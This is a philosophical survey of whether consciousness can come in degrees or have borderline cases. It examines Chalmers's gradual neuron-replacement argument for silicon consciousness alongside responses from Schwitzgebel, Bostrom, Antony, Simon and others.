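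Perhaps "conscious" has a sharp border for a reason that does not apply to "heap". People used the word "gold" for thousands of years without knowing that gold is the element with 79 protons. The word could still pick out gold exactly, because gold is clearly distinct from other metals. *Vague, So Untrue* argues that neither people's usage nor the naturalness of the candidate properties is enough to give "red" one exact meaning. If being conscious is more like being gold than being red, careless usage would not blur the border, and the cut-off would mark a real division in nature.

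Dualists are under particular pressure to accept such a border. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, argues that dualists who think vagueness belongs only to language must deny that it can ever be vague whether a thing is conscious. If some large objects are conscious and others aren't, the laws connecting matter with experience must then be perfectly precise, and a slight change to one particle could determine whether an object is conscious. Goff finds this very implausible. As his title suggests, he thinks such dualists must accept panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout the physical world.

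Goff's complaint resembles Chalmers's point about a few molecules, but it applies to any series connecting a conscious thing to an unconscious one, with or without silicon, including the stages by which an embryo becomes a child. A dualist who rejects panpsychism and denies that experience can be vague must accept an exact border somewhere, whatever he thinks about Robot. He can make this border more plausible by supposing that experience is extremely faint just on the conscious side of it. Chalmers can allow this for the embryo, whose functional organization is changing, but his case against fading rules it out for the replacement series.

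Comparing consciousness with heaps therefore only partly helps someone who believes in sudden disappearance. If the border of "conscious" is like the border of "heap", it is not very mysterious that its position looks arbitrary, but it is hard to see how so much could be lost there. If the border marks a real division in nature, a great deal could be lost there, but Chalmers can then ask what kind of law puts it at that point, and the comparison with heaps provides no answer. Mogensen tries to show that a border like that of "heap" could still coincide with a large loss, using an analogy with fading handwriting in which yellow socks stay bright yellow until the last legible sentence.

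## Can consciousness come in degrees, and would that avoid a sharp last step?

It is hard to accept that a single step in the replacement series could eliminate the whole experience of a basketball game. If consciousness comes in degrees, experience could instead diminish along the series until a system with almost none is followed by one with none, so the last step would remove very little. But people who say that consciousness comes in degrees mean different things. They may mean that experiences differ in intensity or richness, that one system can be more conscious than another, or that "this system is conscious" can be partly true.

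Hardly anyone denies that experiences differ in intensity and richness. A throbbing headache is more intense than a twinge, and watching a basketball game is a richer visual experience than looking into fog. People disagree about whether one system can be more conscious than another. That question is separate from whether "conscious" is vague. Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, compares the words "tall" and "scientist". Both are vague, but one person can be taller than another, whereas nobody can be "more scientist" than anybody else. So a word can have borderline cases without standing for something that comes in degrees.

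The reverse is also possible, as with Simon's light, which is on however dim it is. Simon thinks "conscious" is an adjective with a minimum standard, as "bent" seems to be. One rod can be more bent than another, but the slightest bend makes a rod bent. "Tall" is different, because everybody has some height but not everybody is tall. Simon therefore denies that "she is conscious" is ever true to a degree.

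### Is anyone more conscious than anyone else?

According to *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains blog, it makes no sense to talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness. A patient may be only partly awake as the anaesthetic takes effect, but there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake, so only her wakefulness comes in degrees. This seems right about whether she is conscious, but it leaves open how conscious she is. Similarly, a glass with a little water in it definitely contains water, but less than a full glass.

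Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen raised a different objection in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016). Scientists often rank sleep, anaesthesia and the stages of recovery from a coma by level of consciousness. Bayne and his colleagues argue that these states differ in several ways at once, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. For example, it is hard to say whether a dreamer who has vivid imagery but reasons badly is more conscious than a drowsy person who sees little but knows exactly where she is.

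This is a good objection to a single scale, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. A sprinter and a marathon runner may be fit in different ways, with neither fitter overall, but both are fitter than someone who can barely climb the stairs. If Joe's colours, sounds and headache are all fainter than Dave's, Joe has less experience than Dave on any reasonable way of weighing them.

Lee was also cautious in 2020. He listed aspects of experience that come in degrees, such as intensity, duration, complexity and precision, and advised people to discuss those directly until they understood what an overall amount of consciousness would be. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (Lee, 2023), he defends the view that consciousness comes in degrees. He argues that the best-known objections fail and that, although the answer ultimately depends on which theory of consciousness is true, most theories imply that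 it does.

A theory can base consciousness on a graded quantity without implying that consciousness itself comes in degrees. Passing an exam depends on a graded mark, but one candidate who passes hasn't passed more than another. Likewise, a theory might require a certain amount of information sharing in the brain for consciousness without implying that more sharing makes anyone more conscious. So a defender of degrees has to explain which graded properties count as degrees of consciousness, and Lee offers an analysis of this.

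Comparing consciousness to a light can hide the difference. Lee points out in *The Light & the Room* that consciousness might be either the inner light or the room it illuminates. The light is whatever makes an entity feel some way at all, and the room is what it feels like to be that entity. Rooms vary in how much there is to see. When Joe's reds turn pink and the roar of the crowd becomes a rumble, the room is emptying, but the light is still on. We can still ask when Joe stops having any experience at all, however little his experience contains by then.

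### The last step

Suppose Dave's experience scores 100 for richness, Robot's scores 0, and the surgeon replaces the neurons in 100 equal stages. In the table, sudden disappearance happens just after the halfway point.

| Stages completed | Richness if experience fades | Richness if it disappears suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Dave) | 100 | 100 |
| 50 (Joe) | 50 | 100 |
| 51 | 49 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |
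| 100 (Robot) | 0 | 0 |

If every system is either conscious or not, there is a cut-off whether consciousness fades or disappears suddenly. Fading only moves the cut-off to the end and makes it smaller. If the total loss is 100 units, fading spreads it over a hundred steps of 1, so the last step removes 1 unit instead of all 100.

The contrast between fading and sudden disappearance grows as the steps get smaller. Each stage replaces about a billion neurons, so if the surgeon replaces them one at a time, a steady fade loses about a billionth of a point with each neuron. If she replaces a few molecules at a time, each loss is even smaller. Sudden disappearance still loses all 100 points in one step. Chalmers's point about a few molecules is therefore a difficulty for sudden disappearance but not for fading.

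This assumes that richness can take any value. Lee points out that a dimmer switch may turn smoothly or click through ten settings, and the light comes in degrees either way. If experience had only ten equally spaced levels above zero, most replacements would change nothing, and ten would each remove a tenth of Dave's original experience. Replacing fewer neurons at a time wouldn't make the last loss smaller. A defender of fading who wants to avoid sudden losses needs the levels to be very close together.

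Even a tiny last step may seem too large to someone who cares whether anyone is there at all. A subject still experiences something after stage 99, but no subject remains after stage 100. The step before that removes just as much richness of experience but leaves a subject. If it is absurd for a subject's existence to depend on one neuron, gradual fading does not remove the absurdity.

*Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) uses "gradualism" to mean more than that experience comes in degrees. According to the paper, if experience came into being gradually, there must have been stages at which it was partly present and partly absent. This doesn't follow if experience could start as something tiny but definite and then grow. The paper also remarks that it seems dualistic for experience to switch on suddenly while the biology changes only smoothly. That worry is much weaker if experience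 starts tiny, because a small change in experience would then accompany a small change in the body.

### Does Chalmers object to every cut-off?

Chalmers defines sudden disappearance as the loss of a rich experience. In a genuine fade, he says, colours must stop being bright before they vanish, and some of the subtle distinctions between shades must go before others. If all the distinctions lasted until the end and then vanished together, that would also be sudden disappearance. He would not need these conditions if he objected to every cut-off, because even a faint last experience ends at one.

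His remark that it is odd if n elements cannot be conscious but n + 1 can suggests the opposite, because he says nothing about how rich the new system's experience would be. Taken as a general principle, the remark would rule out the small last step of a fade as well as a large drop. If consciousness is also sharp, we could argue directly from Dave to Robot without discussing whether Joe could be wrong about his experience.

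The principle would also apply far outside the replacement series, ruling out a first conscious animal or a system just too simple to be conscious. Chalmers accepts much of this. Schwitzgebel reports that he reaches a panpsychist conclusion on which even a thermostat might have the simplest kind of experience. But most people who doubt that silicon can be conscious also doubt that thermostats are, so they have little reason to accept the principle. Chalmers's replacement argument is more persuasive if he objects only to a large drop.

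His objection to sudden disappearance then doesn't apply to a small last step, but the systems just before that step must have faded experience. After stage 99, the patient has one hundredth of Dave's experience and still complains about the deafening noise, so he is even more mistaken than Joe.

Shortening the fade leaves fewer systems with faded experience but makes each drop larger. If experience fades from 100 points to 0 in k equal steps, each step removes 100/k points, and k − 1 systems have faded experience. With k = 100, each drop is only 1 point, but 99 systems are wrong about their experience. With k = 2, only one system is wrong, but experience drops by 50 points twice. Even one mistaken system is enough for Chalmers's objection, and the only way to have none is k = 1, which is sudden disappearance.

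### A pennyworth of experience

Schwitzgebel calls the view that consciousness begins with a tiny but definite speck of experience the Luminous Penny View. He doubts that anything has so little experience, unless it is extremely simple. A lizard, for instance, has complex visual abilities, so if it is conscious at all, we would expect it to see more than a tiny grey dot. We could look for the minimum in ants or snails, but their senses are also much more than minimal. If we keep looking in simpler creatures, we either come close to panpsychism or have to accept that some animal takes in a lot of sensory information but experiences only a single dot.

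Schwitzgebel gives other reasons to doubt that consciousness begins with a single speck of experience. Some theories say that a creature is conscious only if it represents its own mental states, but it is hard to imagine an animal whose only self-representation is "I exist". The brain states between dreamless sleep and waking are also complicated, and nothing about them suggests that they would produce exactly one speck of experience. He makes an exception for panpsychism and integrated information theory, which allow very simple systems to be conscious. Starting with a somewhat larger amount of experience doesn't solve the problem, because it combines the difficulties of a minimal beginning with those of a dramatic one, though perhaps in a milder form.

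Every system in the replacement series distinguishes shades of red as well as Dave does. If experience shrank along the series, the last conscious system would process the whole game but experience only a speck of it, which is the greatest possible mismatch between ability and experience. If experience has to match ability, it cannot shrink along the series at all.

Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue can reply that the tissue, at least, becomes simple. If experience lasts until the final replacement, a single living cell among a hundred billion chips is enough for a speck of it, and it is hard to explain why a lone neuron in a dish would have none. If experience ends earlier, say with forty billion neurons left, the last conscious system has a speck of experience and several times as many neurons as a monkey. Those neurons might be scattered among chips, which could matter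 if neurons have to act on one another directly. But then experience depends on the connections between neurons rather than their number, and the defender needs to say which connections matter.

Schwitzgebel assumes that the smallest experience would also be simple. If intensity and complexity can vary separately, as Lee's list suggests, a lizard might experience a complex scene with almost no intensity. This would avoid the mismatch, but it is not clear what "intensity" would mean. Low intensity can't just be darkness. Chalmers suggests that Joe's experiences might have darkened almost to black, but seeing only black is still a visual experience, whereas you have no visual experience at all of what is behind your head. Someone who defends degrees of consciousness needs to explain how the experience itself could diminish while everything in it looks the same.

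### The same experience, but less of it

Nick Bostrom describes a change of this kind in *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006). He suggests that Joe might see the same bright red as Dave and feel the same throbbing headache, but there would be less of the experience. He means "less" in the sense that there is less pain in the world when one person has a headache than when two people have exactly similar headaches.

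Bostrom first has to show that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than one shared experience. If they shared one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, which seems morally absurd. In an infinite universe, which he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state would almost certainly occur somewhere whatever we did, so nobody could ever cause any additional pain. Whether your brain produced experience would also depend on brains in distant galaxies. It might start at 10.32 tonight because it had entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later because it had entered one that another brain had already been in.

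To get fractions of an experience, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and then makes its parts unreliable. An AND-gate, a basic component of a computer, should output 1 only if both inputs are 1, but Bostrom's version gives the right output only 99 per cent of the time. A thousand such operations would all come out right only about once in 23,000 attempts, but suppose that a whole run happens to match the program exactly. If the gates are almost perfectly reliable, the computer has surely run the program and had the experience. If their outputs are completely random, it has only mimicked the program by chance and had no experience.

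In the cases between these, there is no more reason for one part of the experience to exist than another, so the sounds cannot disappear before the colours. Bostrom also finds it implausible that the whole experience would vanish at an exact level of reliability. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its quality stays the same, so a computer might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience. Even if it is indeterminate whether the computer has run the program, he thinks we could use fractions to describe such cases more precisely.

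If quantity fell in this way along the replacement series, Joe would be right about the uniforms, the noise and his headache. He wouldn't notice that he had only half as much experience as Dave, but this would not be a bizarre mistake. People can't tell by introspection how much experience they have in Bostrom's sense, just as they can't tell whether an exact copy of their brain exists somewhere else.

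Mogensen replies that Bostrom has to explain how the series ends. If lowering the quantity of experience always preserves its character, then Robot is conscious. If lowering it preserves the character only until the final step, a vivid experience suddenly disappears at that step, and Bostrom offers no objection to Chalmers's claim that this is implausible. Mogensen also distinguishes the proposal from degrees of truth, because on Bostrom's view it can be completely true that Joe is conscious even though he has only half an experience.

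Bostrom would presumably say that the experience disappears at the final step, since a quantity of zero is no experience. But the loss at that step might be small. If a hundred people with identical headaches recover one after another, the last recovery removes no more pain than any other, although afterwards nobody has a headache. Similarly, if the quantity of experience matches the proportion of neurons left, a system with one remaining neuron has a hundred-billionth of a vivid experience, and the last replacement removes only that.

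Mogensen is right that this counts as sudden disappearance by Chalmers's definition, because the colours are still bright at the end. But Chalmers's objection to a brute discontinuity is much weaker if the quantity of experience falls smoothly to zero. Mogensen's own example of fading handwriting also ends with a vivid last experience, so he can't reject a view for that reason alone.

The greater difficulty is that Bostrom gives no reason for the quantity of experience to fall as neurons are replaced. He gets fractional quantities from unreliable parts, but each chip works as reliably as the neuron it replaces. He also assumes that a suitable computer would be conscious. If so, Robot probably is too, and its experience need not fade. This matters less to Bostrom than to someone who wants to use his idea against silicon consciousness, because he claims only to undermine Chalmers's argument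 and accepts that the principle of organizational invariance may be true on other grounds.

An opponent of silicon consciousness could reject Bostrom's assumption about computers and say that only living neurons add to the quantity of experience. But then the order in which the neurons are replaced becomes a problem. When all the gates in a computer are equally unreliable, every part of the experience is affected equally, but a surgeon could replace all the neurons that process vision first. The opponent would have to explain why this reduced the quantity of Joe's whole experience of the game, including what he sees, rather than making him blind.

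## Why do some philosophers hold that experience cannot have borderline cases?

Someone who thinks Robot is unconscious doesn't have to say exactly where in the series experience ends. They could say that for Joe, or for systems a little further along, it is indeterminate whether there is any experience. Many philosophers think this makes no sense. They accept borderline cases of baldness, and some accept borderline cases of pain, but they hold that any creature, at any moment, either definitely has some experience or definitely has none. If they are right, Chalmers's choice between fading and sudden disappearance covers every possibility.

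### Half an experience

A borderline case of consciousness is hard to imagine. We can imagine that a garden snail feels something, perhaps the damp soil under its body, or that it is a small machine that feels nothing. Schwitzgebel observes that when people try to imagine something in between, they end up imagining one or the other. A dim, muddled feeling of dampness is still a feeling. The same happens when we imagine waking up. We may picture a dreamless sleep and then a moment of confusion about where we are, but the confusion is already an experience.

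Colin McGinn turned this intuition into a claim about the concept of consciousness. He thinks that the world must appear in some way to a conscious creature, and that we cannot imagine being a creature for which it is indeterminate whether it does. He contrasts consciousness with life, which could have emerged gradually through things neither plainly alive nor plainly inanimate. He thinks the first consciousness may have been very slight, but some creature must definitely have had it. *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) examines his argument in detail. Searle agrees that a system is either conscious or not, although he adds that conscious systems differ in degree. Chalmers writes that either there is something it is like to be a mouse or there isn't, and that we cannot settle the question by choosing a definition.

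Even people who later defend borderline consciousness can find it hard to imagine. In a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, Schwitzgebel says that he can picture a man gradually going bald or a bottle hanging half out of a backpack. He could not picture a similar borderline case of consciousness, although he saw no plausible place for a sharp line among our evolutionary ancestors. According to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye used to argue that consciousness is vague, but in a 2021 book he argues that something about it must be sharp, because we cannot conceive of borderline cases.

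The intuition that experience has no borderline cases is about creatures themselves, not our evidence about them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of Tye's book, gives the example of earthworms, which move purposefully but have rudimentary nervous systems. We may never agree on whether they are conscious. Someone who shares the intuition can accept this, but will say that earthworms either are or aren't conscious and that we are failing to discover which.

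Chalmers's remark about the mouse doesn't quite express the intuition, because it has the form "either p or not p", and both epistemicists and supervaluationists accept every sentence of that form. They agree that a man with thinning hair is either bald or not bald, and still count him as a borderline case. To rule out the mouse as a borderline case, Chalmers has to add that one of the two options is determinately true, which logic alone doesn't guarantee for either the mouse or the man.

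Some philosophers also argue that half an experience is already an experience, so any amount is enough. This makes "conscious" more like "has some money" than like "rich". But even "has some money" can be vague. Schwitzgebel points out that if your last dollar is on its way to a creditor, it may be indeterminate whether you have any money. The amount is clear, but whether it still counts as yours is not. Similarly, a borderline experience might be a brain process that is neither determinately an experience nor determinately not one, rather than a very small experience.

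### Asking what a borderline experience is like

Schwitzgebel gives his main reply to the intuition in *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) and repeats it in his 2023 paper. He thinks people reject borderline consciousness because they cannot imagine what it would be like. But if a snail is a borderline case, there is nothing it is determinately like to be that snail. Anyone who imagined what it was like would have imagined the wrong thing, so the demand to imagine it is paradoxical.

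Schwitzgebel compares it with refusing to believe in a shade that is only sort of green until someone matches it to a sample of definite green. Similarly, if you look for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only definitely bald men, you won't see any, because the filter excludes them. He also imagines a schoolchild who hears about *i*, the square root of −1, and objects that nobody can count 3*i* sheep. The child is right about the sheep, but mathematicians use imaginary numbers without contradiction.

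We can still conceive of borderline consciousness in a more limited way, by supposing that something lies between clear cases of experience and clear cases of its absence. With a correct theory of consciousness, we could do better. Suppose we knew that consciousness depends on the brain's global workspace, that a workspace of size X is definitely enough, and that one of size X − 1,000 is definitely too small. We could then study workspaces of size X − 360 and learn how creatures with them behave. Schwitzgebel thinks that people familiar with such cases might gradually stop feeling that they had to imagine them from the inside.

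This is a good answer to anyone who argues directly that borderline experiences cannot exist because we cannot imagine them. It is especially strong against McGinn. As Chin points out, McGinn also thinks that we cannot conceive of a physical explanation of consciousness, but he blames this on the limits of the human mind and does not conclude that consciousness is nonphysical. Our inability to imagine borderline experiences might have the same cause.

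The reply isn't evidence that borderline experiences exist, and Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that it is. He also allows that the demand would be fair if something about consciousness guaranteed that we could meet it. Goff, for example, thinks that we learn an experience's essential nature when we attend to it in the right way. If he is right, perhaps we should also expect to understand borderline cases of experience.

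Schwitzgebel answers that introspection is fallible, and that you can know what something essentially is without knowing how to classify its borderline cases. Knowing that gold has 79 protons, for example, doesn't tell you whether 79 protons held unusually far apart count as gold. Besides, the experiences we attend to are clear cases. Borderline ones might be rare, hard to notice, or found only in other animals.

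Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon offer a different reason to think the demand is fair, based on the nature of vagueness. They argue that if a word is vague, people who understand it must be able to make sense of its borderline cases, and that we cannot do this with "conscious".

### Antony's missing series

In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Antony (2006) observes that anyone who understands an ordinary vague concept knows roughly where its borderline cases lie. Someone who understands "red" cannot seriously suppose that black is a borderline shade, and someone who understands "child" cannot suppose that a 70-year-old is a borderline child. But someone who understands "conscious" can suppose that only humans are conscious, that the border lies somewhere near fish, or that plants and even rocks are conscious. Antony suggests that people who call fish borderline cases are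 relying on their belief that consciousness is a complex physical process, rather than on the concept of a conscious creature. Such processes usually have vague borders.

Chin replies that Antony never explains why every vague concept should limit us in this way. If we expect scientists to discover which creatures are conscious, it is no surprise that we can entertain many different answers. The term "dangerous dose" seems to support Chin. It is vague, because no exact number of milligrams makes a dose dangerous. Yet before anyone has tested a new drug, the borderline doses might be anything from a milligram to a hundred grams. Antony could answer that we know roughly how likely harm must be before we call a dose dangerous, but don't know which doses carry that risk. For consciousness, nothing seems to correspond to the likelihood of harm.

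He argues for a similar point at greater length in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). Chin and Schwitzgebel both reconstruct the argument, and its main steps are as follows.

1. If a concept is vague, people who are competent with it can conceive of its borderline cases.
2. To do this, they must be able to represent a series of cases, from ones to which the concept clearly applies to ones to which it clearly doesn't, in which some feature that all the cases share varies gradually.
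3. Any feature we might use in such a series for "conscious state" either implies consciousness or doesn't.
4. Features that imply consciousness, such as having a felt quality, cannot belong to the states at the non-conscious end.
5. Features that don't imply it, such as patterns of brain activity, are not part of our ordinary concept.
6. So we cannot conceive of borderline conscious states, and since we are competent with the concept, it is sharp.

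Antony contrasts consciousness with baldness. Our idea of baldness involves people, heads and quantities of hair. We can imagine a row of people who all have heads, each with slightly more hair than the last, and see that the ones in the middle are borderline bald. Antony thinks that our idea of a conscious state contains nothing that can vary in this way to produce borderline cases. Differences in intensity or duration don't produce them, because even a weak or brief surge of consciousness is enough to make a creature conscious.

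Antony excludes brain activity because the ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral between theories. Materialists, dualists and idealists (who think that reality is fundamentally mental) disagree about what consciousness is, but they are all talking about the same thing. Antony thinks that building brain activity into the concept would favour the materialists. He then extends his conclusion from states to creatures, since a creature is conscious if and only if it can have conscious states. He admits that he has not ruled out every possible feature, and challenges his opponents to find one that works.

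#### Does the series need a single measure?

Berit Brogaard objected, in an unpublished 2010 paper, that Antony's requirement is so strong that even "bald" would fail it. Simon, who reports her objection, thinks Antony wants the shared feature to explain which cases are clear and which are borderline. Two men may have the same number of hairs, but one has them spread evenly over his scalp and the other has thick hair at the sides and a bare crown, so the quantity of hair doesn't determine which of them is bald.

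Antony could reply by letting several features vary together, such as the number, thickness and arrangement of the hairs. "Bald" would then meet the requirement, and he could still say that we have no such set of features for consciousness. Brogaard's objection therefore shows only that he has to loosen the requirement. He cannot loosen it too far, however. Simon objects that the requirement as Antony words it is too weak, because it demands only that clear cases, borderline cases and clear non-cases have something in common, and everything in the series at least exists.

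#### Brain activity as the missing feature

Chin thinks the argument fails at step 5. A dualist can agree that conscious states go together with certain patterns of brain activity, so she can, without becoming a materialist, describe a series in which that activity gradually changes. Simon similarly objects that someone might think the concept of consciousness requires a conscious being to be fairly complex. Complexity comes in degrees, so it could supply the gradual variation that Antony asks for.

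These replies technically meet Antony's requirement, but it isn't clear that they help us conceive of a borderline experience. We can see from their hair that the men in the middle of the row are borderline bald. But the dualist can describe the brain activity in the middle of her series perfectly and still think that each pattern either definitely produces experience or definitely doesn't. Although the brain activity varies by degrees, nothing in our concept of consciousness connects the middle of the series with borderline consciousness.

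#### A concept we only partly understand

Antony accepts that our concept of consciousness might change. In 1750, people did not recognize viruses as borderline cases of life, and now many do. But he thinks biologists first had to develop theories powerful enough to replace the older views. Until materialists explain consciousness as successfully as biologists have explained life, he says, the sharpness of our concept gives us reason to doubt theories that imply borderline cases.

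Chin finds this picture of science implausible, because the biologists who developed the new theories would have had good reason to think them false while developing them. This objection is not decisive, since scientists can sensibly explore an idea they think is probably wrong. But Chin also argues that people who already have good reasons to be materialists are entitled to use a vague concept of consciousness before anyone has a complete theory. That seems fair, provided those reasons don't depend on the claim that consciousness is vague.

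Schwitzgebel's simpler reply is that we may not be fully competent with the concept "conscious", if competence with a vague concept requires a good grasp of its borderline cases. In 1500, people who talked successfully about gold and life might still have thought that lead shades gradually into gold and that a sharp border separates living from non-living things, when the truth is closer to the reverse. So a concept can seem sharp even if the thing it refers to has borderline cases.

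Antony's argument gives us good reason to think that we can't picture a borderline case with our present concept of consciousness. This could be because consciousness is sharp or because we don't understand it very well, and the argument doesn't support one explanation over the other.

### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon tries to close this gap with a general claim about what makes a case borderline. For example, a man called Al who is 5 feet 10 inches (178 centimetres) tall is a borderline case of "tall" in a room of ordinary-sized European men, and anyone who has mastered the word can see why from his height. Simon calls a description like "5 feet 10 inches" a positive characterization. "Borderline case of 'tall'" is also true of Al, but it isn't a positive characterization, because it doesn't show what makes him borderline.

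Simon argues that every borderline case of every term has a positive characterization, because competent speakers can be sensitive to vagueness. When someone is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, certain responses are appropriate, such as withholding a verdict. Simon thinks that being a borderline case consists at least partly in such responses being appropriate. If so, something about the case must make them appropriate.

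He combines this claim with a familiar thought experiment. A zombie, in the philosopher's sense, is a physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no experience. Simon's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every borderline case of a term has a positive characterization.
2. Zombies are conceivable. Even if you knew every physical fact and had completely mastered your language, you couldn't deduce that anything had experience, or even that anything was a borderline case.
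3. If a physical description were a positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious", you could deduce from it that something was a borderline case.
4. So no physical description is a positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious".
5. No other description is one either.
6. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

Suppose the surgeon tells you that Joe has fifty billion neurons and fifty billion chips, and explains exactly how each of them works. If Simon is right, you cannot infer from this that Joe is a borderline case, because all of it is consistent with Joe definitely having no experience. An equally thorough account of a man's scalp could show you that he was borderline bald. Simon says the same about other series philosophers have suggested, including one in which a brain's neurons move gradually apart while tiny devices keep them in communication.

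Simon's argument improves on Antony's. Even if a conscious being has to be complex, a zombie could be just as complex, so we cannot show that a system is a borderline case by describing its complexity. Simon does not assume that zombies are possible. He addresses his argument equally to dualists and to the many physicalists who think zombies are conceivable but impossible.

#### Can we describe a borderline case from the inside?

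Step 5 is harder to establish, because there are many ways to describe experience without using physical terms. Simon admits that he has no general principle for ruling them out. He goes through other philosophers' suggestions and argues that none works.

Some explanations of why a case is borderline merely restate that it is borderline in a more complicated way. Suppose that consciousness is identical to brain activity at roughly 40 cycles per second, and that someone's brain is a borderline case of "roughly 40 cycles per second". It seems to follow that the person is a borderline case of consciousness. But Simon says that this conclusion follows from the logic of the description. Nothing about 40 cycles per second shows a competent user of the word "conscious" why this person should be a borderline case.

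Simon concedes that "pain" may be vague at its border with "tickle", but this doesn't make "conscious" vague, because both are experiences. To get a borderline case of consciousness, we would need a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing at all, but for which it is vague which of the two it feels. Explaining what makes that creature a borderline case is just as hard as the original problem.

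Some ordinary experiences may also seem to approach the border. Tye once suggested a hearing test, in which the sounds in your headphones get quieter until you are no longer sure whether you heard anything. Italians have a word, "dormiveglia", for a state between sleep and waking. Simon replies that in all these cases the experience could still end at an exact point, even if we don't know where it is.

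But an epistemicist would say the same about a row of balding men, and Simon wants his argument to be acceptable on any of the main theories of vagueness. So the mere possibility of a hidden cut-off cannot disqualify the hearing test. Simon has to say that it is appropriate to withhold a verdict about the balding men because they are borderline, but that we withhold one in the headphones case only because we are ignorant. Someone who already believes in borderline experience will not accept this difference.

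Simon allows one exception, based on Russellian monism. On this view, physics describes how matter is structured and how it behaves but leaves out its inner nature, which explains consciousness. If we had concepts for this inner nature, they might show us why some systems are borderline cases. Simon calls the view very speculative, but he limits his conclusion to allow for it.

#### What the zombie argument assumes about words

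The argument depends heavily on step 1, which is plausible for words like "tall", "rich" and "orange". We can learn an ordinary fact, such as someone's height or income, and see that the case is borderline. But on Simon's own account, "conscious" is unusual because hardly any rules of use connect it with physical facts. A competent speaker can't tell from the physical facts about Dave that he is conscious, though he definitely is. So if Joe is a borderline case, it isn't obvious why a competent speaker should be able to tell that from the physical facts about him.

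Simon thinks it counts in favor of his claim that it fits the ordinary cases and also makes a new prediction about a difficult one. But we have no independent way to check this prediction, and the ordinary cases all involve words with the connections that "conscious" lacks. If experience is a brain process, and that process has borderline instances, a physicalist can say that these are borderline experiences whether or not anyone could recognize them from a description. Schwitzgebel answers Simon in the same way, and thinks the argument moves too quickly from our inability to characterize borderline cases to the conclusion that there are none.

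### Can we always know that a case is borderline?

Hall (2023) criticizes Antony and Simon for an assumption about vagueness in general, that a sufficiently competent person can tell when a case is borderline. Most philosophers who write about vagueness think that borderline cases preclude knowledge, so that nobody can know whether a borderline bald man is bald. Hall argues that these two assumptions together have a plainly false consequence.

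To see why, think of a girl who is growing up. At some point, she stops being definitely a child and becomes a borderline case. Suppose that there is a time at which it is itself borderline whether she is a borderline child. We can then argue as follows:

1. If something is borderline, someone who has mastered the language and has all the relevant facts can know that it is borderline.
2. If it is borderline whether something is so, nobody can know whether it is so.
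3. Suppose it is borderline whether the girl is a borderline child.
4. By 2, nobody can know whether she is a borderline child.
5. By 1, if she were a borderline child, someone could know it. So she is not a borderline child.
6. By 1 again, someone can know that the supposition in 3 is true. This person can go through steps 4 and 5, and so can know that the girl is not a borderline child.
7. This contradicts 4, so the supposition in 3 is false.

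The same reasoning would show, for any other word, that it can never be borderline whether something is borderline. But the borderline region of "child", like that of "heap", seems to have no exact beginning. Even epistemicists, who think that it has one, deny that we can find it. If borderline cases were never themselves borderline, we could in principle discover when the girl first became a borderline case.

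The derivation is about an ideal speaker, so it isn't undermined by Simon's claim that ordinary speakers can be ignorant or mistaken about which cases are borderline. His own argument about zombies also depends on what an ideal speaker could deduce. He could instead reject the second assumption, but he would then have to explain how anyone could know that a man was bald when the man was a borderline case.

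A better response would be to weaken the claim about positive characterizations. Perhaps every vague term has some borderline cases with a positive characterization, even if others lack one. "Child" meets this condition, since a competent speaker can presumably recognize a 14-year-old as a borderline child, even if it is unclear exactly where the borderline region begins and ends. "Conscious" would still fail if Simon is right that none of its supposed borderline cases has a positive characterization. Hall's derivation doesn't refute this weaker claim.

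The weaker claim is harder to support, however. Simon held that borderline cases have positive characterizations because, in his view, having one is part of being a borderline case. He loses that reason once he admits that some borderline cases lack them. He can still point out that every familiar vague word has borderline cases that we recognize, but he has already said that "conscious" is unlike the familiar words. Many things about consciousness are surprising, and his argument shows that if "conscious" is vague, its vagueness is surprising too, because no physical description could reveal its borderline cases to us.

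#### Indeterminate without being vague

Even if Simon is right, his argument leaves open that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a system is conscious, because he doesn't count everything indeterminate as a borderline case. Saul Kripke raised the possibility that nothing about how people use the word "plus" settles whether it means addition or some other operation that gives different results for certain numbers. If so, it might be indeterminate what 67 plus 58 is. Simon thinks that "plus" still wouldn't be vague, because competent speakers can't be sensitive to the indeterminacy.

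He leaves open whether "conscious" is indeterminate in a similar way. This matters for the replacement series because an opponent of Chalmers only needs it to be neither determinately true nor determinately false that Joe has experience, whether or not philosophers of language would call this vagueness. The intuition about the snail counts against every kind of indeterminacy, but Simon's argument counts only against vagueness.

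### Are some experiences closer to the border?

A reader who commented on *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* raised an objection that compares clear cases, so it doesn't require imagining borderline ones. A definitely bald man with a little hair is closer to being a borderline case than one with none, and one definitely green shade can be closer to blue than another. But it is hard to think of two definitely conscious states where one is closer to being non-conscious. Hearing a faint sound seems to be as clear a case of experience as hearing a loud one. If definitely conscious states never differ in this way, perhaps consciousness has no borderline cases.

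Schwitzgebel suggests two answers to this problem in his 2023 paper. One is to deny that clear cases of a vague property always differ in how close they are to the border. Cars, buses and bicycles are all clearly vehicles, and none seems closer to the border than the others. Yet there are borderline vehicles, such as a motor home without its wheels or a piece of cardboard used as a sled. The familiar kinds of experience might likewise all be equally far from a border that we rarely encounter.

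The other answer is that some conscious states are closer to the border because they are less vivid, harder to introspect or less widely available to the rest of the brain. A state with too little vividness, for instance, might be a borderline case. This would give us at least a partial idea of how to approach a borderline case from the inside, though Schwitzgebel prefers not to rely on this answer.

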